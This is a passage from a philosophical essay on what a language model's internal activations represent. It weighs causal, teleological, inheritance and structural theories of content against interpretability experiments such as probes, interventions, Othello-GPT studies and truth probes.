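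Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat a language model's activations, rather than the text it prints, as the states that might be true or false. Suppose one pattern of activation, H, normally occurs when a model processes text about horses.

Two causal chains lead to H. The short one starts when a user types a question containing the word "horse", which becomes a token and passes through the early layers. The long one ran while the model was in training:

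**horses → writers' perceptions and beliefs → training text → weights → H**

The Stopping Problem arises for an internal state H that the token "horse" produces in a language model. The causal chain leading to H includes horses, what writers believed, a pattern of words in the training text, and the token itself, and H could be about any of these. If the model takes in only text, the tokens screen off everything before them, because the same tokens would produce H in the same trained model whether or not there were any horses.

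This chain also has middle links that already have content, unlike the retinal pattern in the chain from a cow to a visual belief. The training text is full of opinions about horses, so "what people say about horses" is a serious rival to "horses" as the content of H.

H clearly doesn't mean that a horse is present, since people mostly ask about horses when there isn't one nearby. If H has a content, that content is more like the general concept HORSE.

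The Disjunction Problem arises because writers use the word "horse" for many reasons. A shop describes its toy horses, some chess players call the knight a horse, and novelists write about fictional horses. The woman at the gate, who mistook a cow for a horse in the dark, may write in her diary that she saw a horse. If the diary enters the training text, a cow has helped to produce H. By the simple causal rule, H means *horse, toy horse, chess knight, horse in a story, or cow on a dark night*.

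The surrounding words could rule out some of these causes. If talk of bishops and pawns produces a different pattern of activation, chess knights don't cause H. But the surrounding words don't help with the diary, because the woman wrote exactly what she would have written if the animal had been a horse.

### The Vector Grounding Problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model's vectors and outputs mean anything in themselves, or only to the people who interpret them. Their question updates Stevan Harnad's Symbol Grounding Problem of 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which defines unfamiliar symbols with more unfamiliar symbols. A language model seems to be in the same position, with vectors in place of symbols.

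Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding pictures to a model's training data does not by itself explain *referential* grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it is about. In their thought experiment, implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and engineers train a model to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The model would connect the word "horse" with sights, sounds and movements, but it would still be connecting some records with others.

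They argue that some language models have this connection, because the models stand in the right causal and historical relations to the world. They don't claim that the models understand anything. Goldstein and Levinstein also conclude that language models represent the world. They go through five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- The state carries information about the world.
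- It affects what the system does.
- It takes part in recognisable reasoning.
- Its structure matches that of what it represents.
- It comes from a process of selection.

They use experiments on the insides of networks to argue that language models meet all five. They leave open whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires would require.

Meeting these conditions would show that a model's activations represent something, but not that H represents horses. The theories behind the conditions assign different contents to the same state, as Neander's and Millikan's do in the case of the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open what exactly language models represent, so we have to work out what each theory implies separately.

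### Correlation and causation

Goldstein and Levinstein have two replies to the worry that a text-only model has no causal contact with animals. First, cats cause text about cats, which causes the model's activations, so a long causal chain connects cats to those activations. Second, representation may not need such a chain. In an example from Stampe, a barometer's reading represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other and a drop in air pressure causes both.

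These replies show that a model trained on text can still be connected to the world. But they don't settle which link in the causal chain an internal state is about, and every extra link is another candidate. Roche and Sober's result about causal chains makes it harder to say that H is about horses. Most horses never prompt anyone to write a word, whereas the right tokens produce H nearly every time, so if a state is about its most reliable cause, H is about the tokens.

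*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) presents the Disjunction Problem to machine-learning researchers, who often call any useful internal encoding a representation. Landau and Keren don't object to this as engineering vocabulary, but measuring how well an activation tracks something doesn't show that the activation is about that thing.

Fodor's asymmetric dependence deals fairly well with toy horses. People call the toys "horses" only because they call the animals "horses", so the toys' power to cause H seems to depend on the animals' power to cause it. The token "horse" is harder to exclude, because once training has ended and the weights are fixed, it would go on producing H even if everyone started calling the animals something else. The link between horses and H depends on the link between the token and H, but not vice versa, so Fodor's conditions favour the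 token as the content of H.

If "stallion", "Pferd" and a description of a hoofed animal that people ride also produce H, no single token can be H's content. But as with retinal patterns, ruling out each token separately doesn't show that H is about horses.

### What training selects for

Teleosemantic theories need a source of function, and Goldstein and Levinstein find one in training. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the model's predictions, much as natural selection preserves traits that help animals survive. Unlike mutations, these adjustments aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because with either process it makes sense to distinguish working properly from failing.

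They seem right about that, but the first stage of training rewards only correct predictions of the next token. If the text reads "The horse ate the hay", a model does well by predicting "hay" after "The horse ate the", whatever the horse really ate.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be a good means of predicting words. A model that has to predict a physics textbook, for example, would do better with some grasp of physics. This may be true, but it reverses the order of means and end that Neander relied on. A toad's visual system responds to retinal patterns as a means of responding to worms, whereas a language model, if it tracks facts about horses, does so as a means of matching text.

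We can see the difference by changing the distant cause while keeping the near one fixed. The toad goes hungry if the retinal pattern stays the same but there is no worm, whereas the model's score doesn't change if the facts about horses change but the training text stays the same.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that predicting tokens can't supply the right function. They look instead to a later training stage called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which has four steps.

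1. Developers choose prompts, and the model produces several answers to each.
2. Human workers rank the answers by standards such as helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these rankings.
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model.

Whether an answer is true depends on the world and not just on other text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training a model to give true answers gives it the function of producing true statements, so a false statement from it is a misrepresentation. The model can have this function without being right very often, just as an animal's predator detector can have the function of detecting predators without being right very often.

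The difficulty is that the feedback has a causal chain of its own:

**fact → worker's belief → ranking → reward model → weights**

The workers would have ranked a false answer the same as a true one if they had believed it. Different facts would therefore not have changed the training, as long as the workers' beliefs stayed the same. So the model's function might be to produce answers that workers believe are true, which is the Stopping Problem again.

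A defender could point out that developers told the workers to reward truth, and that people who check their facts are usually right. This is a reasonable account of what the developers wanted. But if their intentions make truth the function, the model's states get their content from other people's thoughts, as Luke's may. If the history of rewards determines the function instead, approval determined the reward whenever workers approved of a false answer or disapproved of a true one.

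The teleological theorist has a stronger case when the reward depends on the thing itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Hill and colleagues in which an artificial agent explored a virtual room and received the names of unfamiliar objects, such as "dax". When the agent was then told to pick up a dax, its reward depended on whether it picked up the right object, not on anyone's opinion of the object.

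Adding a body doesn't automatically have this effect. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Nobody adjusted the language model according to whether the robot succeeded, so its successes gave the model's states no function. Similarly, CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, doesn't acquire the function of representing the world just from being trained on pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the function depends on the standard that training applies, and that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient.

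More tentatively, they suggest that a prompt can give a model a temporary function. If a user gives several examples of colour names with their numerical codes, the model can learn the task without any change to its weights. Its answers then have a standard of success outside the text, but only while that prompt is in use.

Under Wu's definition of the kind of representation that needs explaining, a failure must count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just by a standard that outsiders apply. The system must also use the state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, not just to the state's position in a statistical pattern. The second requirement is hard to test. Later layers of a network respond only to numbers, but brain cells also respond only to the signals that reach them, whatever those signals are about.

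Even if a model's answers have the function of being true, we can't infer from that what H is about. Landau and Keren recommend finding out which internal states contribute to success at a task and how later parts of the network use them. This could show that H helps a model answer questions about horses, but a theorist would still have to explain why H's contribution concerns horses and not what people write about them.

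### Reference inherited from writers

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned the word from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a language model is another link in this chain of testimony. If so, H could inherit its reference from the people who wrote the training text.

This would solve both the disjunction problem and the stopping problem. The woman's word "horse" meant *horse* even when a cow prompted her to write it, so the content H inherits doesn't include cows. Writers also use the word for horses, not for retinal patterns or tokens, so H would be about horses rather than those intermediate links in the causal chain.

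The proposal assumes that the writers' words and thoughts already have content, so it can't replace a theory of human content. If nothing settles whether people mean *rabbit* or *undetached rabbit parts*, the same is true of the model's states. But it would still be useful to know that the content of artificial states raises no *further* problem.

It is less clear what inheritance requires. A photocopier can pass on a sentence about uranium without any of its own states being about uranium. A person who picks up the word usually intends to use it for whatever other people use it for, but that intention itself has content. So we can't appeal to such an intention in a language model without first explaining how any of its states could have content.

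Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a case that makes many people doubt that a language model inherits any meaning from the text it is trained on. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals, then cuts the cable and answers each castaway itself. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and its signals about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

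Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about what the octopus represents. But they point out that it might form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. A language model that did this could have states about horses in the way physicists have thoughts about electrons. Goldstein and Levinstein admit there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses of this kind. Even if they do, we would still need to know what gives those hypotheses their content.

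Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, hold that we should explain the content of an AI system by *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its history. They also think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings and need to become more general.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that uses a neural network called SmartCredit to assess a customer, Lucie. It gives her a score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given. With different training data, the same program could have ended up assessing people's political views. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that this causal history makes SmartCredit's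 output about credit risk.

But the history leaves open whether the number means that Lucie has a certain level of creditworthiness or that a human assessor would have given her 550. Suppose the assessors always marked down people from one district who in fact repaid their loans. If SmartCredit does the same, its scores for that district are wrong on the first reading and right on the second. Inheritance favours the first reading, because the assessors' scores were about creditworthiness, but the history of rewards favours the second, because training rewarded agreement with the assessors.

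Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network and asks what the first number in its output, 13,483, means. The bank tells her that it doesn't mean anything in particular. Whatever the right answer is, the neuron can't get its meaning from the assessors, because they never wrote down a number for it to match. The case for H having a meaning is somewhat stronger, since H is closely connected with a word that people use, but that connection may not be enough to give H the word's meaning.

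Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that inherited reference would be second-rate. They ask whether a state has meaning apart from anyone's interpretation, not how it got that meaning. Strawson defines derived aboutness by its origin, so a state that inherited its reference from writers would count as derived, just as the page about Mount Fuji does. However, people's thoughts about uranium also depend on what others have thought and said. If those thoughts are really about uranium, the fact that a model's states originate in other people's thoughts doesn't by itself show that they aren't really about anything.

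### The same arrangement inside and outside

Writers tend to mention red and orange together more often than red and green, so the activations for colour words in a model trained on text can be arranged roughly as the colours are. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite evidence of this, as do Goldstein and Levinstein, but neither pair thinks that structure alone determines what the activations are about. Newman's objection applies here too, since many sets of things can share a structure.

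A text-only model learns the arrangement of its activations from the way people use colour words, so the arrangement will normally match that pattern of use at least as well as it matches the colours. In one study that both papers cite, the arrangement also matched a colour space based on how colours look to people. Likeness alone therefore leaves open whether the activations represent colours, colour experiences or the way people use colour words.

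Landau and Keren raise a related objection to the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. To compare two models, researchers check whether pairs of inputs that produce similar activations in one also produce similar activations in the other. The match seems to improve as models grow, even when one works with text and the other with images. Huh and colleagues suggest this is because the models are all approaching the structure of a single reality.

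Landau and Keren reply that agreement between two models doesn't show what either model's states are about. If both put horses close to donkeys, this could be because the animals are alike or because people write about them and photograph them in similar ways. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that models with large training sets develop similar useful structures.

Even some of the agreement may be accidental. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who argue that larger models offer more opportunities for chance matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many matches disappeared, but some similarities remained at a more local level.

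### If content needs experience

Coelho Mollo and Millière set aside the possibility that content depends on consciousness. Goldstein and Levinstein do too, partly because it is hard to say whether an artificial system could have the required phenomenal properties. But if only conscious systems can have states with original content, no history of causes, rewards or testimony could give H such content in a system that isn't conscious.

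This doesn't imply that machines can't have thoughts. Strawson's robots don't show what would be true of a conscious robot. In the draft, he says one might even credit Luke's states with everything genuine intentionality requires except experience.

In the 2005 paper, Strawson requires the subject to have an experience and to take it to be *of* something. By that standard, a language model that had only a faint, vague feeling would have no thoughts about horses. The draft sets a lower standard, by which a baby that hears a sound is in a state about something, even if it has no concepts.

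Even a model with richer experiences might not be thinking about horses. It could be aware only of patterns in text, as a person might enjoy the patterns in a script they can't read. We would need to know whether the model had experiences and what they were like.

Two people could therefore agree about a model's training, inner workings and output, but disagree about whether H has original content because they disagree about whether the model is conscious. They could still agree that it is useful to call H the model's representation of horses, and that if the model prints "Horses have six legs", the sentence is false given its meaning in English. But they would disagree about whether the model itself had made a mistake.

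## How experiments assign content to states of neural networks

Researchers have to find a pattern of activation, such as H, before they can ask what it means. They mostly find such patterns by reading a property off a network's activations, or by changing the activations and seeing how the output changes.

### Reading a property off the activations

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. To test whether a network that processes photographs encodes people's ages, for example, they could record its activations for thousands of faces, train a probe on most of the recordings, and check how well it predicts the ages for the rest. A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A nonlinear probe can combine activations in more complicated ways, so it may do more of the computation itself.

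If the probe predicts age accurately, the activations carry information about age, but they may do so only by tracking features that correlate with it. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, point out that such a network might respond only to wrinkles and long ear lobes. If someone painted wrinkles on a young face and the network classified it as old, it would have detected the wrinkles correctly while getting the person's age wrong. They conclude that the network doesn't represent anything, because it can't detect its own errors. That requirement seems too strict, since it might also imply that the toad that snaps at cardboard represents nothing. But the example shows that a good probe score is compatible with both contents, *old* and *wrinkled*.

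A probe can also succeed because the answer was already obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe's score with a *floor*, the score that simple models reach from a surface description of the input, without using the network. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the gap between them that the probe covers is

**(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).**

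Garg applied this to published probes that read the locations of named places from the language model Llama-2. For places around the world, the larger model's probe explained 0.91 of the variation in coordinates, and the spelling of the names alone explained 0.61. With the ceiling set at 1, the probe covered (0.91 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the gap between spelling and the ceiling. For places in New York City, spelling explained 0.33, and the probes on two sizes of model explained 0.22 and 0.36. Those scores may reflect only the borough names and numbers in the text.

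The result for world places narrows the Stopping Problem slightly, because spelling can't account for all the information the activations carry. But it doesn't rule out links further back in the causal chain, such as the way people write about places. Texts that mention one town often mention its neighbours, so a map of which towns are mentioned together may look much like a map of the world. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) observes that research on probes doesn't always distinguish clearly between "world" and "data".

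### Changing the activations

A network may carry information that it never uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers carry out an *intervention*, in which they edit the activations and check whether the output changes as they would expect if the activations had the supposed content. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein, a model given the text "I ate these" should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If researchers edit the activations for "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using the information about number.

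An intervention can help with the Disjunction Problem. Suppose we add H, the pattern that occurs with text about horses, while a model is writing about a farm. If H meant *horse or chess knight*, we might expect the model to mention both bishops and hay more often. If only hay becomes more likely, we have some reason to exclude *chess knight* from H's content.

Intervening on a state helps much less with the Stopping Problem. If we replace H with the corresponding pattern for donkeys, we would expect the model to write "bray" instead of "neigh" whether H is about horses or about what people write about horses. The result doesn't tell us which of H's causes H is about, because the intervention tests only H's effects.

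*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a state's content often depends on its role in the computation. If two earlier states represent two faces, and a later state depends on whether the faces have the same expression, the later state represents that the expressions match. This is plausible, but it assumes that the earlier states already represent faces and not, say, patterns of pixels. A state's role can give it content in this way only if something else determines what the inputs represent.

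### A network trained on Othello

Researchers have used both methods on a network trained on lists of moves in Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for a square, and the network was given no information about the board, the rules or the colours of the discs. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. They also trained a network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%, so it can't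 have been relying on memorised games.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes misclassified about 25%.

To test whether the network used this information, they edited its activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different disc on one square. They compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. In 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. In 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The network could not have memorized the legal moves for impossible positions, so its predictions seem to depend on something that works like a board.

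### Black discs or my discs

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. Linear probes trained on these labels were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for colours.

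The two sets of labels are related as follows:

| Player to move | Colour of the disc | Whose disc it is |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine |
| Black | White | Yours |
| White | Black | Yours |
| White | White | Mine |

Colour would be hard to recover with a linear probe if the network encodes ownership and turn separately. Suppose the probe adds *a* when the disc is "mine" and *b* when Black is to move, and outputs "black" if the total is greater than *t*. The two black rows require *a* + *b* > *t* and 0 > *t*, which imply *a* + *b* > 2*t*. The two white rows require *b* < *t* and *a* < *t*, which imply *a* + *b* < 2*t*, so no choice of numbers gets all four rows right.

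This result narrows the Disjunction Problem by ruling out *black* as the meaning of the direction that the linear probe found. A black disc that stays on the same square is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and the activation along that direction changes with it.

A ban on disjunctive contents wouldn't have given us this answer, because each content is disjunctive when defined in terms of the other. "Mine" means *black on Black's turn or white on White's turn*, and "black" means *mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn*. We prefer "mine" because the later layers also begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they can use ownership directly but would have to work out colour.

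The interventions alone don't settle whether the network represents a disc's colour or whether it belongs to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Editing by colour, as in the original experiment, left 0.12. The two methods do about equally well because, on any one turn, making a disc "mine" is the same as giving it the mover's colour.

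Comparison with Garg's floor also favours ownership over colour. The floor is the accuracy of a model that uses who placed a disc on each square, and when, but not any later changes of colour. This model was right about a square's colour 80% of the time, compared with 74% for Garg's linear probe for colour, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks colour changes. The linear probe for ownership was right 99% of the time and closed 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

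This representation doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the whole board first became readable. The network may compute legal moves in a simpler way when few squares are empty. Editing the represented board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors.

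### The board or the list of moves

In ordinary Othello, the list of moves and the rules determine the board, so a disc on a certain square is "mine" exactly when the list is one that leads to such a disc. The network's state could therefore be about the disc or about this property of the list. This is the Stopping Problem again, with lists of moves in place of patterns on the retina.

We can at least test whether the state is about a *particular* list of moves, since different lists can lead to the same board. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes such a test by Vafa and colleagues. A network trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. A network trained on random legal games didn't have this fault. Probes could read the board from the championship network too, with an error rate of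 about 9% in the original study, so a fairly good probe score doesn't show that a network responds to the board itself.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) instead changed the tokens, training a network on ordinary Othello and on a version with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The directions that stood for the same disc in the two versions seemed unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. After the best rotation of one set onto the other, the similarity was 0.98. Unrelated directions reached 0.68 after such a rotation, so the match was much better than chance. This makes it unlikely that the states are about particular tokens, but they could still be about a condition on lists, because both versions have the same pattern of legal lists.

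In another of their games, only the two discs at the ends of a long trapped line change colour, so the same list of moves can leave a disc black under these rules and white under the ordinary ones. The network receives only the list, so it must be in the same state for both games until a move shows which one is being played. That state is wrong in one of the games if it means that the disc is "mine", but right in both if it means only that the list *would* leave such a disc under ordinary rules. Chawla and colleagues found activations that encode which game is being played, and could edit them to change the rules the network applied to an ambiguous list. This shows how the network selects a board, but not whether selecting the wrong one is an error about a board.

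Studying more networks doesn't help with this question. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time, but about 3% to 6% of the time when predicting two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard found that the models' activations were very similar once aligned, and took this as strong evidence that the models had learned the layout of the board. The similarity is good evidence that the models share a structure, but Landau and Keren's objection to comparing models applies here too, because all seven learned from the same lists of moves.

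### Legal or familiar, true or commonly said

Cao and colleagues also looked for signs of illegal moves. They measured how far a network's activations shifted from one move to the next, and compared the shifts just before a move with those that followed. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the network had seen only legal moves in training, so every illegal move was also unfamiliar, and the measure could be detecting either illegality or unfamiliarity.

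Probes for truth have a similar problem. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements differ along a single direction in a language model's activations. But their probe for this direction didn't always work on kinds of statements it wasn't trained on. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, it correctly classified statements that one number is smaller than another only 7% of the time in one model and 55% in a larger one.

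A score of 7% is much worse than guessing, so the probe must have found a feature whose relation to truth nearly always reversed. A plausible candidate is whether the first number is larger, which goes with truth in "nine is larger than five" and with falsehood in "nine is smaller than five". Training on both kinds of statement rules out this explanation. A probe trained that way was right about translations between Spanish and English 97% of the time, while a model that used only the wording scored 49%, which is chance level. Transfer between such different subjects narrows the Disjunction Problem, since a cue that works for numbers is unlikely to work for translations.

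But the direction might track what people commonly say or believe instead of what is true, as Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have suggested. People seldom make mistakes in print about which of two numbers is larger or what a common Spanish word means, so truth and common opinion match on nearly all these statements. Garg's comparison with wording doesn't help distinguish the two, because it covers only the words of the statement and not what the training text contained about the subject. Editing the activations wouldn't help much either, because an edit that made a model reject a true statement could have changed either what the model treated as true or what it treated as commonly said.

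A better test would use popular misconceptions, such as the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and truths that few people know. If the probe classified the misconceptions as false and the obscure truths as true, common opinion would be a poor candidate for what the state represents, but what experts write would still be a good one, so the Stopping Problem would remain.

### Units that respond to several things

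A single unit in a network can respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a unit is active when a model processes text about horses or about income tax. By the simple causal rule, the unit means *horse or income tax*.

Many researchers think single units are the wrong thing to interpret. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, networks store more features than they have units by spreading each feature over many units, so each unit takes part in several features. Researchers often look for these features by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They hope each item will correspond to one thing.

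This doesn't always work. A 2024 report that Cao and colleagues cite found only 9 of 180 features of the Othello board this way. Cao and colleagues tried eight kinds of autoencoder in their search for illegal moves, and only some improved on the raw activations. The best raised the figure from 68% to about 75%.

If we search until we find a direction that responds only to horses in our samples, we can't use that selectivity as evidence that networks have no disjunctive contents. We need a further reason to think that the direction, and not the unit, has content. An intervention can provide that reason. If changing the direction affects what the model writes about horses but not what it writes about income tax, the network handles the two topics separately, and this narrows the Disjunction Problem.

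A unit's response can also be disjunctive without being mixed. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for units in the Othello network that follow the rules of the game. As Cao and colleagues explain, the method lists alternative conditions under which each unit is active. A unit might be active if a move would trap discs along a row, a column or a diagonal. These alternatives are connected because any of them makes the move legal. If the unit makes the network more likely to choose that square in every case, it seems reasonable to say that it means *this move is legal*, much as SIBLING covers both brothers and sisters. Nothing similar connects horses with income tax. The difference depends partly on how the rest of the network uses the unit's activity, which a probe alone wouldn't reveal.

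### Colours and directions

Other experiments compare the arrangement of many states with an arrangement outside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Abdou and colleagues, who compared activations for colour words with the way colours look to people and found "a degree of isomorphism".

Any score for such a match needs a baseline. A score of 0.7 from the rotation method used in MetaOthello, for example, would be very weak evidence of a match, because unrelated directions score almost as high.

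Patel and Pavlick tested whether a language model, GPT-3, could *use* such an arrangement. After they gave it shades of red with their numerical codes, it could predict codes for blues. In another test, they showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1, with words for the 1's position. After examples from the north and east, it could name positions in the south and west. It still could when they rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched the usual directions.

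This is evidence of structural resemblance, since the model could work out the remaining directions from their relations to the ones in the examples. But its success with rotated grids also illustrates Newman's objection that structure alone settles little about what is represented. The same arrangement fitted both the ordinary grid and the rotated one, and only the examples determined which way was north.

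*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) makes a more hopeful case for structure. A string of bits can mean different things under different decoders, but the paper suggests that the relations among neural states might allow fewer interpretations. The colour and direction experiments support a limited version of this. Once examples have tied some words to a subject, structure can rule out swapping the others, which narrows the Disjunction Problem. But it doesn't exclude the possibility that the states represent the way people use colour words, so it doesn't help with the Stopping Problem.

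### From features to propositions

Most of these experiments look for *features*, such as being plural or being a horse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains the philosopher David Chalmers's point that the term "feature" obscures a difference between kinds of content. A state might represent an object or a property, such as Paris or being a capital, or it might represent a whole proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Chalmers calls the search for propositional content *propositional interpretability*.

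To identify the proposition a model represents, we would have to know how the model combines the proposition's parts, as well as what those parts are. A model that reads "Paris is north of Rome" and one that reads "Rome is north of Paris" may both have active features for Paris, Rome and being north of something. The Othello probes avoid this difficulty because each is specific to one square, so a single direction can stand for the whole claim that the disc on that square is "mine". Separate probes are feasible for 64 squares, but researchers can't train one for every sentence a language model can take in, including sentences that nobody has written before.

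We would also need to know what the model does with the proposition. It can process "Paris is the capital of Italy" to correct the sentence, continue a story or answer a question about what someone else thinks. Finding this proposition in the activations with a probe therefore wouldn't show that the model treated it as true. A truth probe might help, if it detected truth rather than common opinion.

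Suppose researchers did find a state with the structure of a proposition, and editing it changed the model's answers about France in the expected ways. The state could still mean either that Paris is the capital of France or that people write that it is. If France moved its capital and nobody wrote about it, the state would be false on the first reading and true on the second, but every probe and intervention would still give the same results.
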